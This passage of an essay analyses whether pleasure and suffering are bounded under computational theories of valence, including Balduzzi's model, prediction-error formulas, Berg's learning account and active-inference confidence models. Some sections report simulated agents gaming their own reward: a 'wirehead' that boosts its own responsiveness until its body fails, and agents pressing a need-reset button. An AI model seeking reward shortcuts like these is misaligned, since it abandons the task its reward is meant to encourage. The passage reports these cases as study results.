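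In Balduzzi's model, the animal also feels the correction of a false estimate. He simulated a body that had learned that a cue predicts a loss of energy. When the cue appeared without the loss, valence turned negative, then positive once the cue ended, although the energy reserve barely changed. By the same logic, the sweetener would feel good while the forecast rose and equally bad when the forecast fell back. A cap on pleasure based on estimated need therefore holds under false estimates only if the animal also feels their correction.

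Cabanac tied the pleasantness of warmth and cold to errors in core body temperature. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception*, a later paper, reports that warming or cooling part of the skin can be pleasant even when core temperature is normal, provided that skin temperature is away from its neutral level. A theorist can treat skin temperature as another regulated variable, but if theorists added a new need to explain every new pleasure, the theory would be impossible to refute. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their model doesn't cover social rewards or novelty, which have no known set point.

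### A scale with death at minus infinity

Balduzzi replaces distance from a set point with distance from death. His definition of valence builds on a companion paper, *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which proposes that a system's sensitivities shape what it experiences.

1. List everything the system does, from moving a limb to firing a neuron, and measure how much each action would change if the system's own parameters, such as the strengths of its connections, changed slightly. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
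2. Square all the entries, add them up and take the square root. The result is one number for the system's overall responsiveness.
3. Take the logarithm, which is minus infinity at death, when responsiveness is zero.
4. Identify the internal signals that track what keeps the system going, such as receptors for tissue damage, hormones that reflect energy reserves, and forecasts of either.
5. Valence is the rate at which these signals change the logarithm of responsiveness.

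The fourth step explains why some harm is painless. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so a stroke can destroy a large area of it, and much of a person's responsiveness, without hurting. General anaesthesia also greatly reduces responsiveness without feeling terrible, because the drug acts directly and suppresses the body's signals.

Death, which Balduzzi calls "a floor with no matching ceiling", doesn't by itself limit pleasure. If responsiveness were proportional to the energy reserve E, each doubling of E would add 0.69 to its natural logarithm, however large E already was. Pleasure could then continue as long as E kept doubling.

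The limit arises because the factor that scales activity, m = E/(E + E₀), levels off at 1. If E₀ is 1, a one-unit meal affects a starving body very differently from a well-fed one.

| Reserve before and after the meal | m before and after | Change in log m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 1.1 | 0.091 → 0.524 | +1.75 |
| 10 → 11 | 0.909 → 0.917 | +0.008 |

The same meal gives about 200 times as much valence when the reserve is nearly empty. Balduzzi's simulations also produced a more than tenfold difference between a nearly empty reserve and a full one. This matches the direction of Cabanac's finding, but the result follows from the formula, so it is a check on the model rather than independent evidence for it.

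The potential for infinite suffering depends on the logarithm. At a reserve of 1, m is 0.5. If valence were the change in m, the body could gain or lose at most 0.5. With the logarithm, the same body can gain at most 0.69 but lose an infinite amount.

Balduzzi uses the logarithm because it removes the units of measurement, makes a given loss matter more near death, and fits the common finding that people perceive relative rather than absolute changes. These reasons favour some curved scale, but they don't establish that the scale has no lower bound. For example, if responsiveness has a maximum, dividing by that maximum would also remove the units.

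### Slow starvation and sudden loss

Slow starvation lowers log m at the rate κE₀/(E + E₀), where κ is the leak rate and E is the reserve, so valence at any instant stays above −κ however low the reserve gets. For a leak of 10% an hour and an E₀ of 1, valence is −0.009 per hour at a reserve of 10, −0.05 at a reserve of 1 and −0.091 at a reserve of 0.1.

The total has no limit only if the reserve can keep shrinking forever, and a real reserve can't, because it contains a finite number of molecules. If E counts moles of glucose and E₀ is one mole, a body that goes from one mole down to its last molecule accumulates a total of about −54. The formula drops to minus infinity when the last molecule is gone, but the person would be dead by then. The potential loss is therefore finite, though far larger than the potential gain of 0.69.

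Sudden losses, however, can exceed the leak rate. Exertion and tissue repair take fixed amounts from the reserve. Losing 0.1 units from a reserve of 0.101 changes log m by −4.5 in a single step, and the drop is larger if the loss leaves less behind. But a meal of 0.1 units at a reserve of 0.001 gives +4.5, so in this model the best moments close to death can be as intense as the worst.

Pain in one part of the body has a much tighter limit. Balduzzi simulated injuries in a body with 32 locations. If all 32 contribute equally and an injury signal completely silences one of them, the logarithm of overall responsiveness falls by only 0.016, so an injury can hurt badly only if its signal also suppresses activity elsewhere.

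Balduzzi let the simulated body learn how strongly injury signals should suppress activity to keep its energy and tissue in good condition. The whole body learned to rest when injured, and the more energy a repair required, the more the injury hurt. He limited the strength of this whole-body effect to between −3 and +3, so each unit of injury signal could lower or raise log responsiveness by at most 3. Pleasure and pain have equal limits in this effect because Balduzzi set them that way.

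### Learning to feel good while the body fails

Balduzzi then changed the goal of learning from protecting the body's energy and tissue to maximising the logarithm of the system's own responsiveness. The system learned to increase its activity everywhere whenever it was injured, so injuries felt good at first. But the extra activity placed more load on the injured tissue, and soon the energy reserve collapsed and the tissue was lost. Total valence rose briefly, then fell far below that of the systems that had learned to protect their energy and tissue.

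Balduzzi calls this system a wirehead, a being that stimulates its own reward directly instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Its early pleasure didn't relieve any need. The whole-body effect settled at the upper limit of +3, where one unit of injury signal multiplies activity by about 20. A higher limit would presumably have allowed a stronger feeling. So the claim that positive feeling is relief, and is bounded by need, applies only to the part of Balduzzi's model that deals with energy.

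The cap on net valence holds up better. When the injury signal ends, the whole-body effect returns to its starting level, and the system feels that fall too. The system could keep the gain only by keeping the signal on, but a constant signal gives no further pleasure.

This kind of shortcut can do harm even with a low cap. Metoyer gave some agents a button that reset all their needs to zero. On the key-and-door task, agents with the button succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs, while agents without it succeeded in 71 of 80. In each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could get a total reward of at least 1.46 by completing the task, but never more than 0.75 if it failed, however often it pressed the button. The behaviour of the agents with the button stayed close to random, so the button seems to have disrupted their learning rather than given them a better option. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored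 success in every run.

### Why language models have no valence on this account

Balduzzi holds that only self-sustaining systems have valence. A system is self-sustaining if it depends on something that can run down, bringing the system closer to the point where it stops responding, and if its own actions can affect that thing. An animal qualifies because it depends on an energy reserve that it can affect by eating. A sleeping or restrained animal still counts because it only needs the ability to act.

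Language models fail this test. They need electricity, but nothing they do affects the supply, and they have no internal signal that tracks it. Damage to a model's weights would reduce its responsiveness, but the model can't avoid or repair the damage. Balduzzi also denies that models feel their training, because the error measure used in training comes from outside the model and is unrelated to keeping the model running.

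The verdict doesn't cover all machines. A robot that recharges its own battery but works at full capacity until the battery cuts out isn't self-sustaining, because its responsiveness doesn't decline gradually. A robot would be self-sustaining if a signal of its charge smoothly scaled its responsiveness and it had learned to recharge. Whether it felt anything would then depend on whether its parts interacted closely enough to form a single subject. Simulating a body on an ordinary computer doesn't make the computer self-sustaining, since the computer still gets its power from outside.

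The main support for this condition is that all the beings we think can feel sustain themselves, and that their emotional circuits evolved from systems for regulating the body. But those beings are all animals, which also share nervous systems and an evolutionary history, so we can't tell from them which of these features is necessary. Balduzzi accepts that valence in a system that doesn't sustain itself would refute his hypothesis, but finding such a case would require a way to detect valence that doesn't already assume the answer.

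If a machine did meet Balduzzi's conditions, its design would determine whether its pleasure had a limit. A robot whose responsiveness levelled off as its battery filled would have the same kind of limit as the simulated body. A robot that could keep adding batteries and processors, and whose responsiveness kept growing in proportion, would have no limit.

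## Valence measured against expectation

A person walking down the street constantly reduces prediction errors but usually feels little about the walk. Van de Cruys concludes that feeling probably depends on whether error falls faster or slower than the person expected. He takes the idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, who proposed in 1990 that people compare how fast they are approaching their goals with how fast they expected to, and feel good when progress is faster and bad when it is slower.

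Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, give an example of each. A language learner who finds it easy to chat with a stranger is reducing error faster than expected. Someone with a broken leg can still get around on crutches, but much more slowly than usual, and finds this frustrating.

Van de Cruys still uses the rate of error reduction itself, Joffily and Coricelli's −F′(t), to explain background feelings. Steady error reduction may give a diffuse sense of well-being, while brief, intense emotions come from unexpected changes in the rate. The cap on net valence could therefore still hold for background feelings even if it fails for these emotions.

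### What happens to the cap

Let r be the amount of error removed in one step, which is negative if error rises, and let r̂ be the amount the agent expected to remove. The revised formula is

valence = r − r̂.

Suppose an agent expects error to rise by 5, but the error rises by only 2. Then r is −2, r̂ is −5 and valence is +3. The agent feels good although its error has grown, so the amount of error present no longer limits its pleasure.

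Measuring valence against expectation removes the cap on pleasure and leaves suffering unbounded. An agent with 5 units of error can't remove more than 5 in a single step, and if it knows this, it can't expect to. If its error then stays the same, it can be disappointed by at most 5. But it can expect its error to rise by any amount, so its pleasure when that rise doesn't happen has no limit. Suffering has no limit either, because error can also rise by any amount without warning.

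Over many steps, net valence is the error actually removed minus the error the agent expected to remove. Only the error actually removed has a cap. Expected removal can matter in cases like Van de Cruys's account of laughter, where a sudden rise in error leads the listener to expect slow progress and the punchline then removes the error much faster. Suppose a listener expects the set-up of a joke to add 4 units of error, and it does, so the valence of that step is 0. The listener then expects to remove 1 unit but removes all 4, for a valence of +3. Error is back where it started, and the next joke can give another +3. If valence were just the rate of error reduction, with no expectation subtracted, each joke would give −4 and then +4, for a net of 0.

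This works only while punchlines keep exceeding expectations. A listener who came to expect the removal of all 4 units would get no pleasure from the joke. In general, accurate expectations bring valence to zero, whether error is rising or falling. Expectations that are right only on average have nearly the same effect. If every step brings a surprise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, net valence after 10,000 steps will usually be within about 100 of zero. The total has no fixed cap in either direction, but the average per step shrinks towards zero.

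Expectations that never adjust have much larger effects. Someone who starts with 10 units of error and always expects to remove 1 unit per hour can remove at most 10 in total, so after 100 hours their net valence is −90 at best. Someone who always expects error to rise by 1 unit per hour, but keeps it steady at 10, has a net valence of +100 over the same period. Van de Cruys accepts that people who expect overly fast progress will tend to feel bad, even if their actual progress is very fast. The positive result is harder to believe, since people who always expect things to get worse are not usually happy.

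Learning would correct both kinds of mistake. Van de Cruys suggests that a person may keep their feelings within a given range by updating the expected rate, and with it the neutral point. If so, a lasting change in the rate loses its effect with time, and neither pleasure nor suffering can build up for long from it.

### The expected rate itself

In affective inference theory, valence is the expected rate, r̂, rather than the difference between the actual and expected rates. Its proponents start from a common view in predictive processing, that people are conscious only of their brain's predictions and never of the errors. Valence is conscious, so on this view it can't be the rate at which error falls, but it could be a prediction of that rate.

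The two versions often disagree about whether a moment feels good.

| Expected change in error | Actual change | Plain rate | Actual minus expected rate | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 5 | rises by 2 | −2 | +3 | −5 |
| falls by 5 | falls by 2 | +2 | −3 | +5 |
| falls by 2 | falls by 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| no change | falls by 2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

If valence is the expected rate of prediction error reduction, dread feels bad, which avoids the conclusion that a permanent pessimist is happy. But a pleasant surprise then feels good only if it leads the agent to expect further improvement.

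If expectations are always correct, the expected rate equals the actual rate, so the old cap on net valence returns. False hope removes the cap, because an agent that always expected to remove 5 units and never removed any would get +5 at every step, much as an animal could keep getting pleasure from a sweetener without calories. False dread could likewise produce unlimited suffering, even if nothing bad ever happened.

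Little evidence separates these formulas. Van de Cruys cites an experiment with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may name a different colour. Participants found mismatched words unpleasant at first, but after solving them showed more positive feeling than after matching words. This result fits the plain rate of error reduction. It also fits the comparison with expectation if participants expected the mismatched words to take longer, but nobody measured what rate they expected.

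### Rewards that are better or worse than expected

A reward prediction error is the reward received, plus any change in expected future reward, minus what was expected. It differs from the prediction errors discussed so far because its sign matters. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains that a positive reward prediction error is good news, because an unexpected reward has arrived, and a negative one is bad news. By contrast, when a person misjudges what they are about to see, the mismatch has to be removed whichever direction they were wrong in.

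If valence is reward prediction error, the best possible state is a large positive error, so the argument that pleasure must stop when error reaches zero doesn't apply. The limits depend on the range of rewards and on what the agent expects. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the agent expects 5, the best surprise is +5 and the worst is −5. If it expects 9, the best is +1 and the worst is −9. If it expects 1, the best is +9 and the worst is −1. Being used to good outcomes therefore leaves less room for a good surprise and more for a bad one, while being used to bad outcomes does the opposite.

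This doesn't make the first agent worse off on average. If the reward is always either 10 or 0, an accurate expectation of 9 means that 10 comes up 90% of the time. In ten typical outcomes the agent gets +1 nine times and −9 once, which adds up to zero.

Simple learning rules cap net valence. Suppose each surprise shifts an agent's expectation by a tenth of the surprise. The sum of its surprises is then ten times the overall change in its expectation. Expectations must stay between 0 and 10, so an agent that starts at 5 has a net valence between −50 and +50, however long it lives, and one that starts at 9 has a net valence between −90 and +10. If each surprise shifted the expectation by only a hundredth of the surprise, these limits would be ten times as wide, because the agent would take longer to get used to anything.

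Pattisapu and colleagues use a similar formula in a model based on free energy. The agent's preferences assign a probability to each possible observation, and the utility of an observation is the logarithm of that probability. Utility is therefore negative surprisal, so for discrete outcomes it can't exceed zero. Valence is the utility of what the agent observes minus the utility it expected.

In their simulations, an agent searches a set of connected places for a lost object. Suppose its preferences give a probability of 0.9 to seeing the object and 0.1 to not seeing it. If it thinks it has an even chance of seeing the object at the next place, its valence will be +1.10 if it sees it and −1.10 if it doesn't. If it is 95% sure it will see the object, its valence will be +0.11 if it is right and −2.09 if it is wrong. The published results follow this pattern. An agent that correctly remembered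 where the object was stayed calm throughout. One that was confident but wrong became angry, and when it later found the object, it was more relaxed than an agent that had started with no idea where to look.

### Momentary happiness in a gambling task

Researchers have tested this type of formula on people's reports of how they feel. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people make 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The model that best explained the ratings was

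Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ,

where each sum covers all the trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward if the participant chose it, EV is the average value of the gamble if they chose that instead, and RPE is the gamble's outcome minus its average value. The constant w₀ is a baseline, and the other weights show how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of a new one.

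All three weights were positive on average, and the weight for expected value was lower than the weight for prediction error. The model explained 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. Participants earned an average of £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the start.

Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, and in a smartphone game with 18,420 unpaid players. When they divided the players into 92 groups, all three weights were positive in every group, and expected value weighed less than prediction error in all but one. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*. They mostly confirmed the original results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an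 entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

The two weights give expectation opposing effects on happiness. A gamble with a higher average value makes people happier when they choose it, even if they never learn the outcome, but it also makes any given outcome less of a pleasant surprise. The second effect is larger. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that warns passengers of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay. By their model, the average passenger should end up happier than without any news. The expected delay is three hours, so the announcement is a surprise of +2 hours. In hours, the warning and the announcement together contribute −3w₂ + 2w₃, which is positive only if prediction error has more than 1.5 times the weight of expectation. Dread therefore lowers happiness in this model, unlike in the formula r − r̂, but good news can outweigh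 it.

The equation sets no limit on happiness or unhappiness, since doubling the stakes doubles the effect. But the prizes were at most £3 and the rating scale was bounded, so the experiments can't show what happens with extreme events. The equation also doesn't make all happiness depend on surprise. Someone who received a guaranteed £1 on every trial would stay above their baseline by 2.6 times the effect of a single payment for as long as the payments continued. Rutledge and colleagues expect people in a changing environment to adapt to lasting changes, which would gradually remove this gain.

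The baseline is also not a prediction error. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* reports that the baseline correlates with symptoms of depression, and concludes that the ratings partly reflect a lasting emotional state. A limit on prediction errors would not by itself limit that state.

In the original task, the two outcomes of a gamble were always equally likely, so participants had no probabilities to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had participants learn the probabilities, and made the size of a reward independent of its probability. Happiness followed errors about probability, but errors about the amount of reward had no detectable effect on it.

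If that held generally, it would limit both pleasure and suffering. An error about probability is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, where p is the expected chance of winning, so it lies between −1 and +1 whatever the size of the prize. Someone who was 90% sure of winning would have an error of +0.1 after a win or −0.9 after a loss. The stakes probably matter sometimes, though, since most people would surely be more upset to lose their home than a few pounds.

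### Whether bad surprises weigh more

The happiness equation gives good and bad surprises the same weight, w₃, so it can't show whether bad ones matter more. William Villano and colleagues later studied how students reacted to their exam grades. According to the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020), students' emotions depended much more on the gap between the grade and what they had expected than on the grade itself, and unhappiness lasted longer than happiness.

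A longer-lasting feeling adds up to more, even if it starts at the same strength. Suppose happiness after a good surprise halves every hour, while unhappiness after an equally large bad one keeps 70% of its strength every hour. Adding up the hourly values gives 2 times the initial feeling for the happiness and 3.3 times for the unhappiness. Over a whole life, a difference in duration changes the total just as a difference in weight would.

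*How the magnitude and precision of pain predictions shape pain experiences* compares feelings more directly. Participants received a prediction of how painful a stimulus would be and then rated their disappointment or relief. Compared with correctly predicted pain, pain that was worse than predicted caused more disappointment (effect size 1.20), and pain that was milder than predicted caused more relief (effect size 0.69). Disappointment was also greater when the prediction was precise. An effect size measures a difference relative to how much responses vary, so disappointment was not necessarily 1.7 times as strong as relief, but the difference is in the same direction as in the exam study.

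Even a modest difference in weight would have a large effect over time. If bad surprises weighed 1.7 times as much as good ones, equal numbers of +1 and −1 surprises would average −0.35 each. After a thousand surprises, net valence would be about −350, and it would keep falling without limit. Accurate expectations would reduce this loss by making surprises smaller and rarer, but they couldn't turn it into a gain.

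The way people learn can have a similar effect. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) describes how Villano's students changed their expectations about grades more after good surprises than after bad ones. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 10 with equal probability and corrects its expectation by 30% of a good surprise but only 10% of a bad one. Its expectation settles around 7.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance on average. The average reward is 5, so the agent is disappointed by 2.5 per outcome on average, however long it keeps learning.

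The cap from simple learning disappears in this case because it relied on equal corrections in both directions. An agent that learned faster from bad surprises would come to expect about 2.5 and gain 2.5 per outcome without limit. On this formula, optimistic learners accumulate suffering and pessimistic ones accumulate pleasure. The formula leaves out any pleasure optimists take in looking forward, which is a reason to doubt that valence is only surprise.

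### Berg's claim that learning requires feeling

The happiness studies show that feelings depend on prediction errors, but not that the two are identical. *Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) makes the stronger claim that felt valence is identical to the evaluation a system performs when it learns. To learn from experience, a system needs goals, and it has to choose actions, evaluate whether the results brought it closer to those goals, and change its future behaviour accordingly. Berg holds that the system experiences from inside the same evaluation that an outside observer would describe as a computation.

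In Berg's account, valence depends on how an outcome compares with what the system is trying to achieve, which Berg calls goal-relative prediction error. This differs from surprise. An agent that hopes for a modest reward and gets a windfall is very surprised and feels good. An agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is hardly surprised, but feels bad because the penalty thwarts one of its goals.

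The second case doesn't fit the formula Berg gives for learning from rewards, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V(s) is the total reward the agent expected before the outcome, V(s′) is the total it expects afterwards, and γ discounts future reward. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 10 that it fully expected, and expects nothing after it. Then r and V(s) are both −10, V(s′) is 0, and the error is zero. Under the formula, the bad feeling could come earlier, when the agent learned that a penalty was coming, but Berg says the agent feels bad when it receives the penalty.

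If valence is instead the gap between outcome and goal, the expected penalty feels equally bad every time. An agent with a goal of 2 would get −12 from each penalty of 10 and +98 from each windfall of 100. Expectation would no longer bring feelings back towards zero, so net pleasure and net suffering would both be unbounded. Simply lowering an agent's goals could make it happier.

### Why would the evaluation have to be felt?

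A critic can accept that learning needs information about better and worse, and still ask why a system can't use that information without feeling anything. Berg gives two replies. The first is an analogy with heat, which scientists came to identify with molecular motion because they had no need to assume two separate properties. Berg thinks evaluation and valence are also one property, since both are positive or negative, come in degrees and steer behaviour. The second reply is that the alternative makes no sense, because a system that registers an outcome as bad for its goals and learns to avoid it already fits the description of a system with negative valence.

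Berg's treatment of thermostats undermines the second reply. A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point, registers whether it is too high or too low, and acts to correct it. Berg accepts that a thermostat evaluates but denies that it feels, because it doesn't learn. So evaluation without feeling makes sense, and feeling has to come from using the evaluation to change future behaviour. Berg needs a separate argument for why that step would produce feeling.

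The analogy with heat is stronger, but molecular motion explained what heat does, such as why a heated gas expands. Berg's evidence is mostly that feelings change when evaluations change. In one experiment he cites, the same dose of a painkiller gave people twice as much relief when they expected it to work, and none when they expected their pain to get worse. This would also happen if evaluations merely caused feelings.

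Berg also argues from the mathematics of training. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The loss alone doesn't determine which way to adjust each parameter, so training requires the gradient, which has a sign. But the sign only shows whether to raise or lower a parameter, not whether the network is doing well or badly. If the loss is (w − 3)², the network is equally wrong when the parameter w is 1 and when w is 5, because the loss is 4 in both cases, but the gradient is −4 in the first and +4 in the second.

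### What training would feel like

If Berg is right, training an AI system gives it experiences. Berg expects these to be mostly negative, because every update comes from the system's errors, though he adds that training need not amount to suffering. A finished model whose parameters no longer change would feel nothing, like a thermostat, unless it could still learn in some other way. Berg thinks language models can, because they adapt to new information within a conversation, and growing evidence suggests that this process resembles training. ChatGPT alone handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in early 2026, so the number of experiences could be enormous. Balduzzi denies that models feel their training.

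Berg proposes tests such as reversing the sign of the part of a model that represents better and worse, if researchers can find it. The model should then start to move away from good performance and report feeling good where it previously reported feeling bad. If only its behavior or only its reports changed, that would count against the identity. If both changed, it would show only that the model's reports depend on the evaluation, not that the model feels anything.

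Even if a language model feels its training, the valence of that feeling depends on which formula is right. For example, a model that chooses among 50,000 possible words or word fragments gives them all the same probability before training, so its average loss is 10.8 nats. Training might lower the loss to 2 nats.

- **If valence is the rate at which error falls**, training has a net valence of +8.8.
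- **If valence is the rate compared with an accurate expectation**, the net is close to zero.
- **If valence is the distance from a goal of zero loss**, every step is negative, and the best the model could ever feel is neutral.

Only the last of these supports Berg's expectation, and it depends on treating a loss of zero as neutral. Training doesn't require that choice. If a programmer subtracted 20 from every value of the loss, the gradients would stay the same and the model would learn the same things, but its loss would be below zero throughout training.

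## Valence as a change in confidence

Subtracting 20 from a loss only moves the neutral point, but changing the scale of valence can shift the limit from pleasure to suffering. *Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model of confidence, which ties valence to how well an agent's way of choosing actions seems to be working. The model belongs to active inference, a framework in which agents perceive and act to keep free energy low.

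### From plans to affective charge

The agent chooses among policies, which are sequences of actions such as "check the cue, then turn left". It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) breaks G into three parts: risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how little the observations would reveal about the state of the world. Novelty is how much the agent would learn, and it lowers G.

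The agent then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(−γG). The parameter γ, equal to 1/β, is the agent's confidence in its scores. Suppose two policies have a G of 1 and 3. With γ = 1, the agent gives the better one (G = 1) a probability of 88%. With γ = 10 this rises to almost 100%, and with γ = 0.1 it falls to 55%.

New evidence changes these probabilities. If π is the distribution over policies before the evidence and π̄ the distribution after it, the affective charge is

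AC = (π − π̄)·G.

In words, the charge is the drop in each policy's probability times that policy's G, summed over all policies. If the better policy goes from 88% to 98%, the charge is −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or +0.2. If it drops to 38%, the charge is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −1. So the charge is positive when the evidence favours policies the agent already rated highly.

The agent then updates its confidence with β̄ = β − AC. If β starts at 1, a charge of +0.2 raises γ to 1.25, and a charge of −1 lowers it to 0.5. One figure caption in the paper reverses the sign of the charge, but the main text uses the sign shown here, and *Everything is connected* gives an equivalent update.

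### The rat in the maze

Hesp and colleagues tried the model on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds food, the other gives a shock, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. At first the rat doesn't know where the food is, so checking the cue helps. The food stays on the same side from trial to trial. As the rat learns this, the evidence tends to favour policies it already rated highly, its confidence grows, and it starts going straight to the food.

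Then the food and the shock change places. The rat goes confidently to the usual arm and gets a shock. The policies it rated highest lose probability, so its charge turns sharply negative and its confidence drops. It goes back to checking the cue, and its confidence recovers as it learns the new arrangement.

The reversal hurts because the rat was confident. An agent that assigns a probability of 88% to the better of the two policies above can gain at most 12 percentage points, for a charge of +0.24, but can lose as many as 88, for a charge of −1.76.

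### The same change on three scales

β has to stay positive, since a confidence of 1/β would otherwise be infinite or negative. An agent that starts with β = 1 must therefore have a positive charge of less than 1, while the update rule sets no matching limit on negative charge. This looks like the asymmetry argument again, with the agent's remaining doubt in place of its prediction error.

But charge is a change in β, and the same event also changes γ and its logarithm. Here are four possible updates from β = 1.

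| Affective charge | β afterwards | γ afterwards | Change in γ | Change in log γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | +9 | +2.3 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | +0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| −9 | 10 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.3 |

The worst event in the table is ten times as large as the best when measured as charge, a tenth as large when measured as change in γ, and the same size when measured as change in log γ. Using change in γ also reverses the asymmetry between pleasure and suffering, because γ can rise without limit but can fall by at most 1, its starting value.

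Totals over a life reverse in the same way, provided that each update starts from the β that the last one left. Net charge is then the first β minus the last, so it can't exceed the starting β but can fall without limit. The net change in γ can rise without limit but can't fall below minus the starting γ. The net change in log γ has no limit in either direction. (If a programmer reset β before every trial, positive charges could add up forever, as relief did for Metoyer's agents.)

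So the direction of the asymmetry can depend on the scale, and a theory of this kind doesn't determine whether pleasure or suffering has the limit unless it specifies which scale matches felt intensity. Comparisons between beings also depend on the scale. Suppose one agent's β falls from 1 to 0.5 and another's falls from 4 to 2. The second agent gained four times as much as the first if we measure by charge, a quarter as much if we measure by change in γ, and the same amount if we measure by change in log γ.

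### Is there a natural scale?

One argument for the logarithm, which Balduzzi also makes, is that it doesn't depend on units. Measuring G in bits instead of nats multiplies every β and every charge by 1.44 but doesn't affect changes in log γ. However, other scales don't depend on units either. The charge divided by the starting β must stay below 1 but has no lower limit, while the change in γ divided by the starting γ must stay above −1 but has no upper limit.

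Balduzzi also points out that on a log scale a loss counts for more than an equal gain. This is true if the equal amounts are changes in γ. From γ = 1, gaining 0.5 adds 0.41 to log γ, while losing 0.5 subtracts 0.69. But if they are changes in β, the gain counts for more. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.69 to log γ, while raising it to 1.5 subtracts only 0.41. γ also has no built-in ceiling like the one that limits pleasure in Balduzzi's model.

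Confidence could also be measured by its effect on behaviour, as the probability of choosing the better policy. With the two policies above and γ = 1, this probability is 88%. Higher confidence can raise it by at most 12 points, and lower confidence can reduce it by at most 38, to 50%. On this scale, both rises and falls are bounded, but the largest possible fall is greater than the largest possible rise.

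Only people's reports of how they feel could settle the matter. An experimenter might produce the same proportional rise in confidence from several starting levels and ask whether people feel equally good each time. The experiment would have to separate confidence from other influences, since *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* found that rewards, prediction errors and comparisons with what might have happened all contribute to how people feel. Hesp and colleagues left fitting their model to behaviour and brain data for later work, so the rat shows that the mechanism runs but does not establish that people feel this way.

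### How large a charge can get

The update rule doesn't limit negative charge, but the agent's preferences do. When one policy loses probability, others gain the same amount, so the size of a charge, positive or negative, can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest G among the agent's policies. In a small maze, finite preferences keep this gap finite.

Hesp and colleagues gave food a preference of +4 and the shock a preference of −6, with neutral outcomes at 0. These preferences are again logarithms of relative probabilities, so the rat behaves as if it considered food about 55 times as likely as a neutral outcome, and a neutral outcome about 400 times as likely as a shock. If we ignore what the rat might learn, G is 10 higher for a policy certain to end in a shock than for one certain to end in food, so a choice between the two can't produce a charge below −10.

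The modellers put the shock further from neutral than the food, so any extra weight this gives the shock comes from their choice of numbers. Other modellers have chosen differently. In *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026) gave their agent a preference of +5 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Their agent sorts cards by a hidden rule and can discard candidate rules that it no longer needs to explain what it has seen. In one run it settled on the right rule after trial 25, while an agent that couldn't discard rules took until trial 33. The model reproduces the sudden rise in confidence that goes with a flash of insight. Discarding rules needs no new evidence, so on this account an agent could come to feel better just by thinking.

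Another limit on positive charge is that the distributions before and after the evidence both depend on γ, so the charge changes as γ does. Doulfoukar and colleagues handle this by moving β halfway towards its target and then recalculating.

A made-up case with 1,000 policies shows the effect. One policy has a G that is 3 lower than the others, which gives it a probability of 2% when γ is 1. If evidence then makes this policy certain, the first calculation gives a charge of 2.9, which would push β below zero. But a more confident agent would have favoured that policy from the start, so it would have gained less from the evidence. A charge of 0.64 and a γ of 2.7 satisfy the equation, and at that γ the policy's initial probability would have been 79%.

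### Being sure of a bad outcome

If valence is rising confidence, an agent might feel good when it correctly predicts a bad outcome. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that invests with four partners, each of whom may share the return or keep it. The agent separately tracks its confidence in its model of each partner. The charge from a partner's response is α ln(p/0.5), where p is the probability the agent gave to that response and α sets the strength of the effect.

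With α = 1, a response the agent was certain of gives a charge of +0.69, one it gave a 50% chance gives 0, and one it gave a 1% chance gives −3.9. The charge is 0.69 minus the surprisal of the response, so it again has an upper limit but no lower one. Confidence, however, is limited in both directions. Shah and Pashea allow β only five levels, from 0.5 to 2, so γ can at most double or halve from the middle level. When they made α 160 times as large, the range over which β moved grew only about sevenfold.

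This kind of charge doesn't cancel out over time, because it compares each prediction with a coin flip rather than with the agent's previous state. Suppose an agent knows that its partner cheats 90% of the time. Over ten typical rounds, the agent gets +0.59 in each of the nine rounds when the partner cheats and −1.61 in the one when it doesn't, for a total of +3.7. That total could keep growing forever, even though the partner kept the agent's money.

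Shah and Pashea say that their measure is not felt valence, and their results fit this. In the simulation, confidence correlated at −0.66 with how surprising a partner's responses were, but at only 0.09 with the payoff. If the measure were felt valence, reliable betrayal would feel good and unexpected kindness from a cheat would feel bad.

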